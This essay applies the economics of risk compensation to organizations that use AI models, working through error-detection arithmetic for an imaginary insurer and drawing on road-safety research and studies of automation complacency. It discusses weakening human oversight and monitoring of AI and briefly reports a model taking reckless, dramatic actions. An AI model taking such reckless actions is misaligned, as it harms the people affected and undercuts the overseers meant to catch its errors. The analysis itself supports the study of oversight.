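# Risk compensation when better AI models reduce organizational vigilance

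## What risk compensation means for an organization that uses AI

Risk compensation occurs when people respond to a safety improvement by changing their behaviour in a way that offsets some or all of the gain. For example, a driver with better brakes may follow the next car more closely. Economists call this the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that American drivers had offset nearly all the gains from car-safety rules. Organizations that use AI models can do something similar. As a model makes fewer mistakes, the people using it have good reason to check it less and to trust it with work they would once have kept from it.

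An imaginary insurer uses a language model to draft 1,000 letters a month telling customers whether it will pay their claims. The model gets one letter in ten wrong, so two clerks read every letter before it goes out, and they catch nine mistakes in ten. The insurer then buys a better model, which gets one letter in fifty wrong. The clerks now read for hours without finding anything. After a few months, their manager moves one of them to another job and tells the other to read only a sample. Whether customers now receive fewer wrong letters than before depends on how far the share of mistakes caught has fallen, which nobody at the insurer has measured.

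Something close to this has already happened in software. Coding agents are AI systems that write and change code on their own. In May 2026, Simon Willison, a programmer with 25 years of experience, wrote that as these agents became more reliable, he stopped reviewing every line they wrote, "even for my production level stuff".

### The parts of organizational vigilance

Organizational vigilance is everything an organization does to notice a model's errors and stop them from doing harm. The most familiar part is human review, where a person judges a single output before it takes effect. Monitoring means watching the system as it runs and stepping in when something looks wrong. Auditors check finished work to find out how often it was wrong and which errors the reviewers missed. All of this depends on staffing, meaning how many people do the work, how long they have for each case, and whether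 they could do it without the model. Someone also needs the authority to hold back an output, reverse it, or switch the model off.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual labels for the human's role in oversight. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches and handles exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The label alone is little evidence of whether anyone checks the AI's work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI models that build, defend and test software, therefore pairs each condition for effective review with something an organization can measure. For instance, competent reviewers should catch planted faults without the model's help, and the time allowed for a decision should exceed the time a competent reviewer needs. If a machine is known to make errors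 and its operator never overrides it, the operator is not reviewing its decisions, even if the written procedure requires it.

### Reduced checking and riskier use

An organization can use up a safety gain from a better AI model in two ways. It can check less, with less monitoring, review or staffing for the same use of the model, or it can use the model in riskier ways, by giving it more cases, higher stakes or more freedom to act. Some economists call reduced checking "crowding out", because one safety effort displaces another, and reserve "risk compensation" for riskier use. In an organization it makes sense to use "risk compensation" for both, because the same manager often makes both decisions based on the same good record.

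Both channels appear in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that accompanied the model's limited release. Anthropic described the model as the best-aligned it had released, meaning that its behaviour best matched what its developers intended, but judged that it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model so far. The company explained this by comparing the model to a mountain guide. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs and follow that guide to more dangerous places, which can more than cancel out the extra care. Anthropic's staff had come to use the model "often with greater affordances and less frequent human-interaction" than earlier models, where affordances are a model's tools and permissions.

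Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the system card, reported that the company's monitoring had improved since the previous model. Direct human contact decreased while automated monitoring improved, so the company did not become less vigilant in every respect. The update put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models", and the system card attributed the increase mainly to greater capability and the new uses that came with it.

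Usage figures support the same conclusion, though they are harder to interpret. Anthropic (2025) found that, among its own engineers, the number of human turns per coding task fell from 6.2 to 4.1 between February and August 2025, while average task complexity rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. A later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent found that the value of the typical task rose by about 25% from October 2025 to April 2026. The shift to harder and more valuable tasks is consistent with riskier use. Fewer turns may mean that people checked less, but they may also mean that the model needed less correction, and none of these figures measures how many errors went undetected.

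*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how a team might first use AI for unit tests and documentation, see good work, and then hand over the tasks of senior engineers with less and less oversight. The reviewers thought this could happen even with a fully aligned model. This is a prediction rather than an observed case, but they considered it highly plausible where oversight is weak.

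### Counting the errors that get through

To tell whether a better model has left an organization safer, we need two quantities. The model error rate, p, is the probability that the model's output on one case is wrong. The detection rate, d, is the probability that oversight catches an error the model has made. Then:

residual error rate = p × (1 − d)

total harm = cases × loss per missed error × p × (1 − d)

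*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) and *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) both build on this product, with slightly different notation. The offset is the share of the expected safety gain that is lost to changed behaviour. The expected gain is what the better model would have brought if checking and use had stayed the same. The numbers for the insurer's 1,000 letters are as follows.

| Situation | p | d | Errors caught | Errors missed | Residual error rate | Offset |
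|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, every letter read | 10% | 0.9 | 90 | 10 | 1% | – |
| Better model, same checking | 2% | 0.9 | 18 | 2 | 0.2% | 0% |
| Better model, less checking | 2% | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 1% | 100% |
| Better model, no checking | 2% | 0 | 0 | 20 | 2% | 225% |
| Best model, no checking | 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.5% | 47% |

With the old model, 10 of every 1,000 letters go out with a mistake. The better model makes a fifth as many mistakes, so if the clerks kept checking as carefully, only 2 would. If they caught only half of the model's mistakes, the number would return to 10, and if they stopped checking, it would rise to 20.

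The best model, by contrast, has an error rate of 0.5%, which is already below the old residual rate of 1%. The insurer could stop checking entirely and still have half as many uncaught mistakes as before, though it would lose nearly half of the expected gain. In general, once a new model's error rate falls below the old residual error rate, only riskier use can bring harm back to its old level, however little the organization checks.

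A manager who watches the number of caught errors will not see any of this. That number falls from 90 to 10 when the better model arrives and the clerks check less carefully, and to zero when they stop checking, which looks like an improvement. Naito makes the formal point that an institution observes, and learns from, only the errors it detects. It has to find the others some other way, through an audit, a complaint or a case with a planted error.

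The insurer's choice to sample letters has a large effect on d, which depends on which letters the remaining clerk reads as well as how many. If the clerk reads a random fifth of the letters and still catches 90% of the errors in them, the overall detection rate d is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and about 16 wrong letters per thousand go out. To keep d at 0.5, the clerk would have to read a random 56% of the letters. But if the clerk can tell which letters are most likely to be wrong, so that the fifth they read contains 60% of the errors, d is 0.54 and about nine wrong letters per thousand go out, slightly fewer than under the old model with every letter read.

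According to *Auditing the Judge* (2026), the error rate among unread letters equals the overall error rate, p, times the share of errors outside the sample, divided by the share of outputs outside the sample. If the insurer reads the targeted fifth, the error rate among the unread letters is 2% × 0.4 / 0.8, or 1%. If it reads a random fifth, the rate is 2% × 0.8 / 0.8, or 2%. The insurer can estimate how good the model is by reading a random sample, but this doesn't reduce the risk of an error for customers whose letters fall outside it.

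Detection can also improve when effort falls. Willison (2026) argued that reading every line had never been the most effective way to validate a change to software. A programmer who starts reading less and testing more may well have a higher d.

### When use expands

The figures so far hold the number of letters and the harm from each wrong letter fixed. With the best model and no checking, total harm returns to its old level only if the product of the two doubles. An organization that has just found out how good its model is could easily reach that point. The insurer might use the model for twice as many claims, or move it from claims for broken phones to claims for house fires, where a wrong letter does more harm.

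Naito gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. AI-assisted development triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5) even though each decision is more reliable. The agency's extra cases come from outside, whereas the insurer would choose to take on more, but the calculation is the same. Extra volume can also reduce checking without anyone deciding to check less. If cases multiply and the reviewers' hours do not, some cases go unread or each gets less time, and d falls.

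Total harm may not be the right measure. Three times as many applications may also bring three times as many useful products, and an organization could reasonably accept more total errors in exchange. Naito answers that where errors are severe or irreversible, the absolute number of serious failures should set the limit. This seems right for drug approvals but less obviously right for letters about phones.

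The loss per missed error and the detection rate can also change when an organization uses a new model the same way and checks it just as carefully. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview took reckless actions less often than earlier models, but that the consequences tended to be more dramatic. The company also noted that more capable models often solve tasks in ways an average user finds less intuitive, which makes casual oversight harder. An organization may therefore overestimate its gain if it assumes the remaining errors are as harmful and as easy to catch as the old ones.

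### When less checking is reasonable

Checking less can be reasonable, because checking takes time from other work. Lijo calculates when to stop by treating checking as a search in which every further minute has the same chance of finding an error that is still there. Each minute is worth less than the one before, because any error is more likely to have been found already. Suppose that an error in a draft takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to put right if it goes out unnoticed. The checker should then stop when the chance of a remaining error has fallen to 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

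At the insurer, a clerk should spend about twelve minutes checking each letter with the old model and about four with the better one, and in both cases 0.85% of the letters go out wrong. The company gets the whole improvement as saved time and none of it as fewer errors, so the offset is complete even though nobody has been careless. Customers benefit only when the model's own error rate drops below 0.85%, and at that point the clerk should stop checking altogether.

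The result depends on the clerk knowing the model's error rate. A clerk who mistakes a 10% error rate for 1% will stop checking after less than a minute and let 8.5% of the letters go out with errors. To establish with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than 0.85%, the insurer would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

It also depends on the clerk caring about all 600 minutes, but a customer or another department may be the one who spends them. When people take more risk because someone else bears the loss, economists call it moral hazard. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), a paper on systems of several AI agents, treats moral hazard and risk compensation as the same effect. They overlap, but risk compensation can also occur when the person taking the risk bears the loss, as when a driver speeds because the brakes are good and then crashes.

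Two other terms describe ways people check too little. Automation complacency is insufficient monitoring of an automated system that usually works. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. A complacent clerk leaves the letter unopened, while a clerk with automation bias reads it and accepts its confident refusal without looking up the policy.

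How an organization should respond depends on whether good models and good checking are substitutes or complements. Two safeguards are substitutes if improving one lowers the value of spending more on the other, and complements if it raises that value. At 1,000 letters a month, raising the detection rate by 0.1 stops ten wrong letters with the old model and only two with the better one. Here the safeguards are substitutes, and an insurer with a fixed budget would have reason to move money away from checking. Riskier use can reverse this. If the insurer gives the better model 10,000 letters a month, the same rise in the detection rate stops 20 wrong letters, twice as many as it did with the old model.

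## How much of a safety gain people give back

At the imaginary insurer, the offset ranged from 0% to 225%, depending on how the clerks and their manager responded to the better model. Theory alone is not enough to determine which figure is realistic. The longest record of attempts to measure an offset comes from research on car safety, because governments count road deaths carefully and new safety equipment often arrives on a known date.

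### Peltzman's claim and its critics

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit safety features including seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices, but they assumed that people would drive the safer cars just as they had driven the old ones. Peltzman thought of drivers as trading safety against what he called "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and saved time. On this view, a safer car makes intense driving less dangerous, so people do more of it.

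To test this, Peltzman related trends in published death rates to economic and other conditions and estimated what the rate would have been without the safety rules. The actual rate was no lower. The abstract of his 1975 article, reprinted in LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, describes the offsets as "virtually complete". His data over time suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars at the cost of more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents, though his cross-sectional data did not show the same pattern. He was most confident that the rules had not affected the death rate, according to a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). He was less sure of the explanation. A summary of his monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) describes the evidence on driver behaviour only as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

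Critics challenged Peltzman's estimate of what would have happened without the rules. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had combined deaths that should have been counted separately and had used poor proxies for some variables. When Robertson accounted for cars and motorcycles separately and dropped the distorting variables, the same model showed that regulation had reduced deaths. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, published with a reply from Peltzman, reconstructed his equations and found them too unstable to support predictions, a serious fault because his method depends on predicting how many people would have died without regulation. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model on richer data and found little or no offset.

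Peltzman has since conceded much of this. In the Chicago Booth Review interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still holds that some offsetting response exists, and says his critics dispute its size in particular cases rather than the basic theory.

### Risk homeostasis

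Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, went further than Peltzman with his 1982 theory of risk homeostasis. He argued that each person has a target level of risk and adjusts their behaviour to stay at it. If that were true, a safety device could not lower the accident rate for long unless it also changed the target.

Wilde pointed to Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Insurance claims fell by 40%, but Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports that they were back to normal after six weeks and deaths returned to their old level within two years. The episode shows that people drive more carefully when a road feels dangerous. It is weak evidence for a fixed target level of risk, because the figures would be the same if drivers were wary of an unfamiliar rule and then got used to it.

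Most researchers reject the claim that people always give back all of a safety gain. Road deaths per person in the United States fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012, and safer vehicles account for much of the fall. Wilde's theory could still hold if the level of risk people accept also fell, but it can't be tested if its defenders assume this whenever deaths fall.

As a general rule, the claim that people give back none of a safety gain is just as implausible as the claim that they give back all of it. The economist Armen Alchian suggested mounting a spear on every steering wheel, pointing at the driver's heart, and predicted that drivers would tailgate much less. Few people doubt that he was right. The disagreement is about ordinary safety improvements, which change the danger by much less.

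### Seat belts

Seat belts protect only the people who wear them, so researchers can separate a belt's protective effect from the effect of any change in driving. If belted drivers take more risks, more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should die as belt use rises. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, tested this with data from all 50 US states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997, during which every state but New Hampshire passed a belt law.

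People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts don't change how anyone drives. In a simple comparison, 1% more belt use went with about 0.16% more deaths outside the car, which could be mistaken for risk compensation. Cohen and Einav controlled for lasting differences between states, then used the timing and type of belt laws to isolate changes in belt use that were unrelated to local danger. The effect on people outside the car became statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 1% more belt use reduced deaths inside the car by about 0.13%.

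The estimated effect on deaths outside cars was indistinguishable from zero, but it was too imprecise to rule out a real increase. However, about 35,000 people a year died inside cars and only 5,000 outside, so even at the unfavourable end of the margin of error, the additional deaths outside would have cancelled only about a fifth of the lives saved inside. The number of lives saved was less than half what the government had expected, but Cohen and Einav traced the gap to how the government had estimated belt use.

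*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for being unbelted were associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths inside cars, and most estimates again showed no effect on deaths outside them. But when populous states were given more weight, upgrading a weaker law to one of these stricter ones was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four versions of the analysis, as risk compensation would predict. Cohen and Einav had also found one increase in these deaths that they could not explain. Some compensation may therefore exist, but not enough to undo the benefit of the belts.

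Direct observation supports the same conclusion. When Newfoundland began to enforce a seat belt law, belt use rose from 16% to 77%, while it hardly changed in Nova Scotia, which had no law. Observers in both provinces recorded speed, following distance, stopping at amber lights and left turns across traffic. Driving changed in much the same way in both, except that Newfoundlanders drove more slowly on expressways after the law.

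### Brakes and racing cars

Anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering during hard braking, produced a very different result in a Munich taxi fleet. Over three years, cabs with anti-lock brakes crashed at least as often as otherwise identical cabs with conventional brakes. Wilde concluded that the drivers with anti-lock brakes had taken more risks. Studies in Canada, Denmark and Germany found that drivers with these brakes tend to go faster, follow more closely and brake later.

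Other data on anti-lock brakes don't fit the full offset that the Munich taxi result seems to show. A 2004 study found 18% fewer crashes between vehicles and 35% more in which a vehicle ran off the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 2010 that motorcycles with anti-lock brakes were 37% less likely to be in a fatal crash, although riders who choose such a motorcycle may be more careful to begin with. The Munich result is good evidence about taxi drivers in one city, but it doesn't establish the size of the offset for anti-lock brakes in general.

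Risk compensation is easier to isolate in stock-car racing. Russell Sobel told Insurance Journal that he could compare the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as their cars became safer (*Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, 2007). *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) used races from NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, and found strong support for the idea that drivers give back some of the safety gain by driving more recklessly. According to Building Speed, a 10% improvement in car safety led to about 2% more reckless driving, and injuries still fell.

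If a crash is 10% less likely to injure the driver but there are 2% more crashes, injuries fall by 8.2% (0.9 × 1.02 = 0.918), so drivers give back about 18% of the gain. Andrew Maness analyzed 662 races from 1994 to 2013 and estimated that recklessness increased by up to 3.8%, according to the blog Sex, Drugs, Economics (2014). By the same arithmetic, a 3.8% increase would offset about 34% of the gain.

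Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a NASCAR rule requiring drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint. The restraint nearly ended serious injuries to drivers, but it also led to more accidents on the track and put spectators and pit crews, whom it did not protect, at greater risk. An insurer's customers are in a similar position if its clerks become less vigilant because the AI model has improved.

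Unlike the other racing studies, *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimated a full offset, with safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 leaving the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The studies support a partial offset in NASCAR, little or none for seat belts, and a nearly full offset for Munich's taxis and early Formula One.

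### When to expect an offset

The differences make more sense if people compensate only when they notice that something has become safer, gain from changing their behaviour, and are free to change it. Racing drivers meet all three conditions, because they know what the new equipment does, a slightly bolder pass can win a place, and the rules allow it. Commuters notice their seat belts, but they gain little from driving recklessly, and traffic and speed limits restrict them. Taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes fall somewhere between, since they can feel the brakes working and earn more by arriving sooner. An energy-absorbing steering column doesn't meet the first condition, because drivers can't feel it do anything before a crash.

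Staff usually notice when their organization upgrades its AI model, because the vendor announces the new version and they soon find fewer mistakes. They respond to how safe the model seems, which may be more or less safe than it is. If a vendor improved a model without telling anyone, users would compensate less, at least until they noticed the improvement themselves.

The second condition probably holds more strongly here than on the road, because a commuter might save a few minutes, whereas the insurer can save a clerk's salary or process twice as many claims. Organizations vary in how freely they can adapt. A manager can often reassign reviewers without asking anyone, but a regulator or a contract may require a person to read every letter. Such a rule controls whether a clerk opens the letter but has much less effect on how closely the clerk reads it.

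Applying the 18% or 34% from racing to AI would be a mistake. But most organizations resemble the taxi driver or the racing driver more than the belted commuter, so the reassuring seat-belt results are a poor guide to what they will do.

### A model in which safety work backfires

Offset can exceed 100% even when everyone involved is rational and well informed. Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows this with a simple model of an AI developer. Other people do an amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI is or how widely it deploys it. The probability that no catastrophe follows is

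P = e^(−C/S)

More capability lowers the chance of survival and more safety work raises it. The developer's payoff is C + k if the world survives and zero if it does not, so k is the value of a world without the AI, compared with the catastrophe. The developer chooses C to maximize its expected payoff:

E = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Differentiating with respect to C gives

dE/dC = e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S]

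This is zero when C + k = S, so the best choice is C = S − k. If S is no greater than k, the developer does best to deploy nothing. Substituting the best choice back into the first formula gives the probability of survival when S is greater than k:

P = e^(−(1 − k/S))

When k = 0, the developer considers a world without AI no better than a catastrophe. The formula then reduces to 1/e, or about 37%, whatever S is, because the developer responds to each improvement in safety by adding exactly enough capability to cancel it.

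When k is positive, which is the more natural assumption, safety work lowers the chance of survival. If S is at or below k, the developer deploys nothing and survival is certain. As S rises above k, deployment becomes worthwhile and the chance of survival falls towards 37%. The developer is better off by its own standards throughout, because the larger payoff outweighs the added danger. More safety work raises the chance of survival only if the developer thinks a world without AI is worse than the catastrophe (k < 0).

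Safety improvements can raise total deaths before they lower them, as aviation shows. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes. Early improvements increased deaths by persuading more people to fly. Later ones made each flight much safer, and people could not offset all of that by taking more risks, because there is little to gain from flying an airliner recklessly.

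### What the result depends on

This result depends largely on the formula for survival. P depends only on the ratio of C to S, so safety work lowers the risk of any given level of capability, and a developer that gets twice as much of it can double its capability at the same risk. Other formulas of this kind give a different constant. In a reply to a comment on *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell tried P = 1 − C²/S with k = 0, and survival stayed at two thirds whatever the value of S.

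The LibreTexts chapter uses a similar model, in which drivers give back the entire safety gain. It sets driving intensity equal to safety features times accident risk and assumes the driver maximizes (1 − risk) × intensity. The driver's best accident risk is then 50%, however safe the car is. The chapter warns that real drivers may not have these preferences. A safety measure that helped only at low levels of capability would not lower the risk of adding more capability, so developers would have less reason to respond by building something more dangerous.

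The other important assumption is that the payoff from capability can grow without limit. Suppose instead that C cannot exceed 3, perhaps because customers have no use for more. The figures for k = 1 follow.

| Safety work (S) | C without a limit | Survival | C with a limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
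| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

Up to S = 4, the limit has no effect and more safety work lowers survival. Beyond that point, the developer has reached the limit, so more safety work raises survival.

The model also assumes that the developer sees the safety work before choosing C and responds at once. In practice there is a delay, during which the world is safer. The modeled developer does no safety work of its own, so the model covers riskier use but not reduced checking. Finally, it assumes that the developer knows the true risk. If the developer believed that the amount of safety work was twice the true amount, it would choose C = 2S − k, and with k = 0 the chance of survival would be 14% instead of 37%.

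Trammell expects safety work to reduce risk overall in most cases, with people giving back only part of the gain. He says he does not know how large that part is for AI.

### Restraint and competition

One commenter replied that the argument depends on "meaningful restraint", meaning that developers are holding back a good deal because of safety worries. The commenter did not think this was happening in 2024. If developers are already going about as fast as they can, safety work can reduce risk without speeding them up much. Trammell largely agreed about 2024 but thought the situation had a good chance of changing, since systems that offer enormous benefits along with large risks would give developers more reason to hold back. By April 2026 there was at least some restraint that safety work could relax, as Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only a limited release.

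The same point applies inside an organization, where restraint is easier to see. An insurer whose clerks read every letter, and which keeps its largest claims away from the model, can relax both precautions when a better model arrives and lose much of the safety gain. A competitor that already sends every letter unread cannot check less than it does now, and if the model already handles all its claims, it keeps nearly the whole improvement. The more careful insurer can still end up safer than its competitor, even though more of its safety gain is at risk.

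Trammell's model has a single developer. Robert Trager and colleagues included rivals in their safety-performance tradeoff model, which Modeling Cooperation, a group that studies competition in AI, turned into an interactive web tool. In the model, each level of safety has a best achievable performance, and companies choose among these combinations while trying to beat one another. A safety breakthrough makes any given level of performance safer, but a company can trade some of that added safety for a more capable system. Companies that don't may lose to rivals that do, so competition can cancel the entire safety gain.

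This continues until companies reach a performance limit, where further gains cost too much to be worth pursuing. In the tool's example, small safety insights don't increase total safety until they make safety cheap enough for companies to reach that limit. After that, every further insight reduces risk. Safety improvements may then help most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already at the limit.

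In the model, safety insights that do not carry over to more capable systems still reduce risk, and helping only the leading company can too. Total risk rises above its starting level only under restrictive assumptions, and the group considers this very unlikely in practice. However, the model leaves out the possibility that safety research raises the performance limit, which would allow some compensation to continue.

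The racing studies lend the competitive part some support, since NASCAR drivers have rivals and give back part of the safety gain. But the drivers still kept most of it, which is a reason to doubt that competition usually erases the whole gain. A company using AI will often reach a limit on riskier use sooner than a company building it. The insurer has only so many claims, and once the model handles all of them, its use can become riskier only if the stakes rise or the model gets more freedom to act.

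## Why attention falls as automation becomes more reliable

In the economic models, someone learns that a system has become safer and decides to take more risk. A reviewer's attention can fall without such a decision. When a system rarely fails, the person watching it comes to trust it and turns to work that seems to need them more. When the system does fail, they respond late or miss the failure. Psychologists have tested each of these steps, mostly in simulated cockpits and cars, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

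### Steady automation and missed failures

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults operate a simple flight simulator. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. When the computer missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel, but warned them that the computer would miss some faults.

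In one condition, the computer caught the same number of the 16 faults in every block, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). In the other, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. In the first block, people in the two conditions did not differ significantly in how many of the faults missed by the computer they caught. In every later block, people with the changeable computer caught more of them. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate with the steady computer stayed low.

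For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the computer's fault detection. People who had worked with the steady computer improved but never caught up with the others. Both groups had performed about equally well when they did everything by hand, so a difference in ability doesn't explain the gap.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people in total. How well people caught failures differed between steady and changeable automation, and the gap became substantial after about 20 minutes. When people only had to watch the gauges, the gap disappeared and they caught failures very efficiently with both kinds.

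These experiments are weaker evidence about better automation than they may seem. When the computer's reliability stayed constant, people whose computer caught 87.5% of faults did not monitor significantly worse than those whose computer caught 56.25%. If both groups really had the same detection rate, less than a third as many faults would have gone undetected with the better computer, and no drop in monitoring would have offset that gain. Monitoring fell because the computer's performance never changed. But with only 24 people divided among four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the two reliability levels, and even the better computer missed one fault in eight.

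One proposed explanation is that people form a fixed idea of a device when they first use it, and each similar experience strengthens that idea. If the device keeps changing, the idea never settles. An AI model that drafts letters equally well every day is more like a device that stays the same.

### Trust at higher reliability

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested automation whose reliability was closer to that of real equipment. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. As reliability rose, they trusted the system more and monitored it less well. Monitoring also got worse as they gained experience, and was worst on the displays that took the most thought to read. Unlike the 1992 experiment, these studies link worse monitoring to higher reliability itself.

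Nathan Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, found that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation were worse monitors overall. Trust may lead people to check the automation less often. Checking less often may also lead them to trust it more, because they see fewer failures and have less reason to doubt it.

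A visible failure lowers people's trust, but perhaps not for long. In *How Can I Trust You?* (2025), 20 people rated their trust in an automated driving system during a drive in which it failed twice. Their trust fell after the first failure, but it was already rising again ten seconds after the second one ended.

In the last step, people respond late when the automation fails. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026), 22 people completed a series of drives with a reliable system, which failed near the end of the final drive. Nineteen intervened only after passing a speed limit sign that the car should have obeyed. Eight of those nineteen came within 1.5 seconds of hitting an obstacle, and two people in the study hit it. Trust had increased only slightly over the series, mostly in the early drives, so the study is better evidence that people respond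 late than that growing trust causes the delay.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Attention to errors can also fall because errors are rare, regardless of how much people trust the machine. People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 by asking volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as a baggage screener looks for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

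Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, reports that people who read mammograms for a living missed 30% of a set of cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a test set where it was common.

The effect was even larger in a baggage-screening game where players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

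A clerk at the insurer is looking for wrong letters, so the model error rate p is also the prevalence of the clerk's targets. When a better model makes wrong letters rarer, the detection rate d can fall even if the procedure, the staffing and the clerk's opinion of the model stay the same.

The mammography miss rate, which was 2.5 times as high when cancers were rare, gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. If the miss rate of the insurer's clerks rose by the same factor when p fell from 10% to 2%, they would miss 25% of wrong letters instead of 10%. Five wrong letters per thousand would go out, compared with ten under the old model and two if d had not changed. The offset would be about 38%.

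But the game's results suggest that making an item rarer could, in principle, increase the number that get through. An item present in 1% of bags and missed 8% of the time gets through in 8 bags out of 10,000, while one present in 0.15% of bags and missed 73% of the time gets through in about 11. This compares the edges of two broad ranges, and the rarest items may also have been harder to recognize. Reading letters differs from searching images, so neither calculation is a forecast for the insurer.

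One explanation is that people stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* explains that searchers often decide nothing is there without ever looking at the target. Eye-tracking studies trace more than a third of the cancers that radiologists miss to this kind of incomplete search.

In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that searchers in their experiment missed rare targets because they had got used to answering "nothing there" and did so too quickly, even when they had noticed the target. They caught many of their mistakes when they were allowed to correct their last answer. An undo button might therefore help a clerk who approves letters too fast, but would do little for one who stops reading after the first paragraph.

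The effect has been hard to remove in other experiments. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven changes to the task, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that searchers detected more rare targets only when the experimenters inserted short periods in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right. This change also increased false alarms, which at the insurer would mean clerks holding back more correct letters.

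### An explanation based on attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and argued that automation complacency and automation bias overlap, with attention central to both. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one, and people give their attention to the tasks that will go wrong without them. This fits the 1993 experiments, in which people monitored the automation well when they had nothing else to do.

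The habit of approving a model's work without reading it is hard to unlearn because it usually does no harm. If an insurer's model drafts letters correctly 98% of the time, a clerk who approves them all unread will be right 98% of the time too. Each unread letter that causes no complaint makes the next one seem safer to skip.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found automation bias in both groups, and in teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. This is a reason to doubt that an organization can stay vigilant just by reminding staff that the model makes mistakes, since participants in the 1992 experiment were given the same warning about their automation before they began.

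Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, proposed instead that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when there is little to do, so that too light a workload is harmful in itself. Giving reviewers fewer other duties should help if competing tasks are the problem, but could make things worse if underload is. The 1993 results favour the competing-tasks explanation, since people with only the gauges to watch did very well. But those gauges developed faults every minute or so, which may have been enough to keep people busy, whereas a clerk who finds nothing wrong all morning has much less to do.

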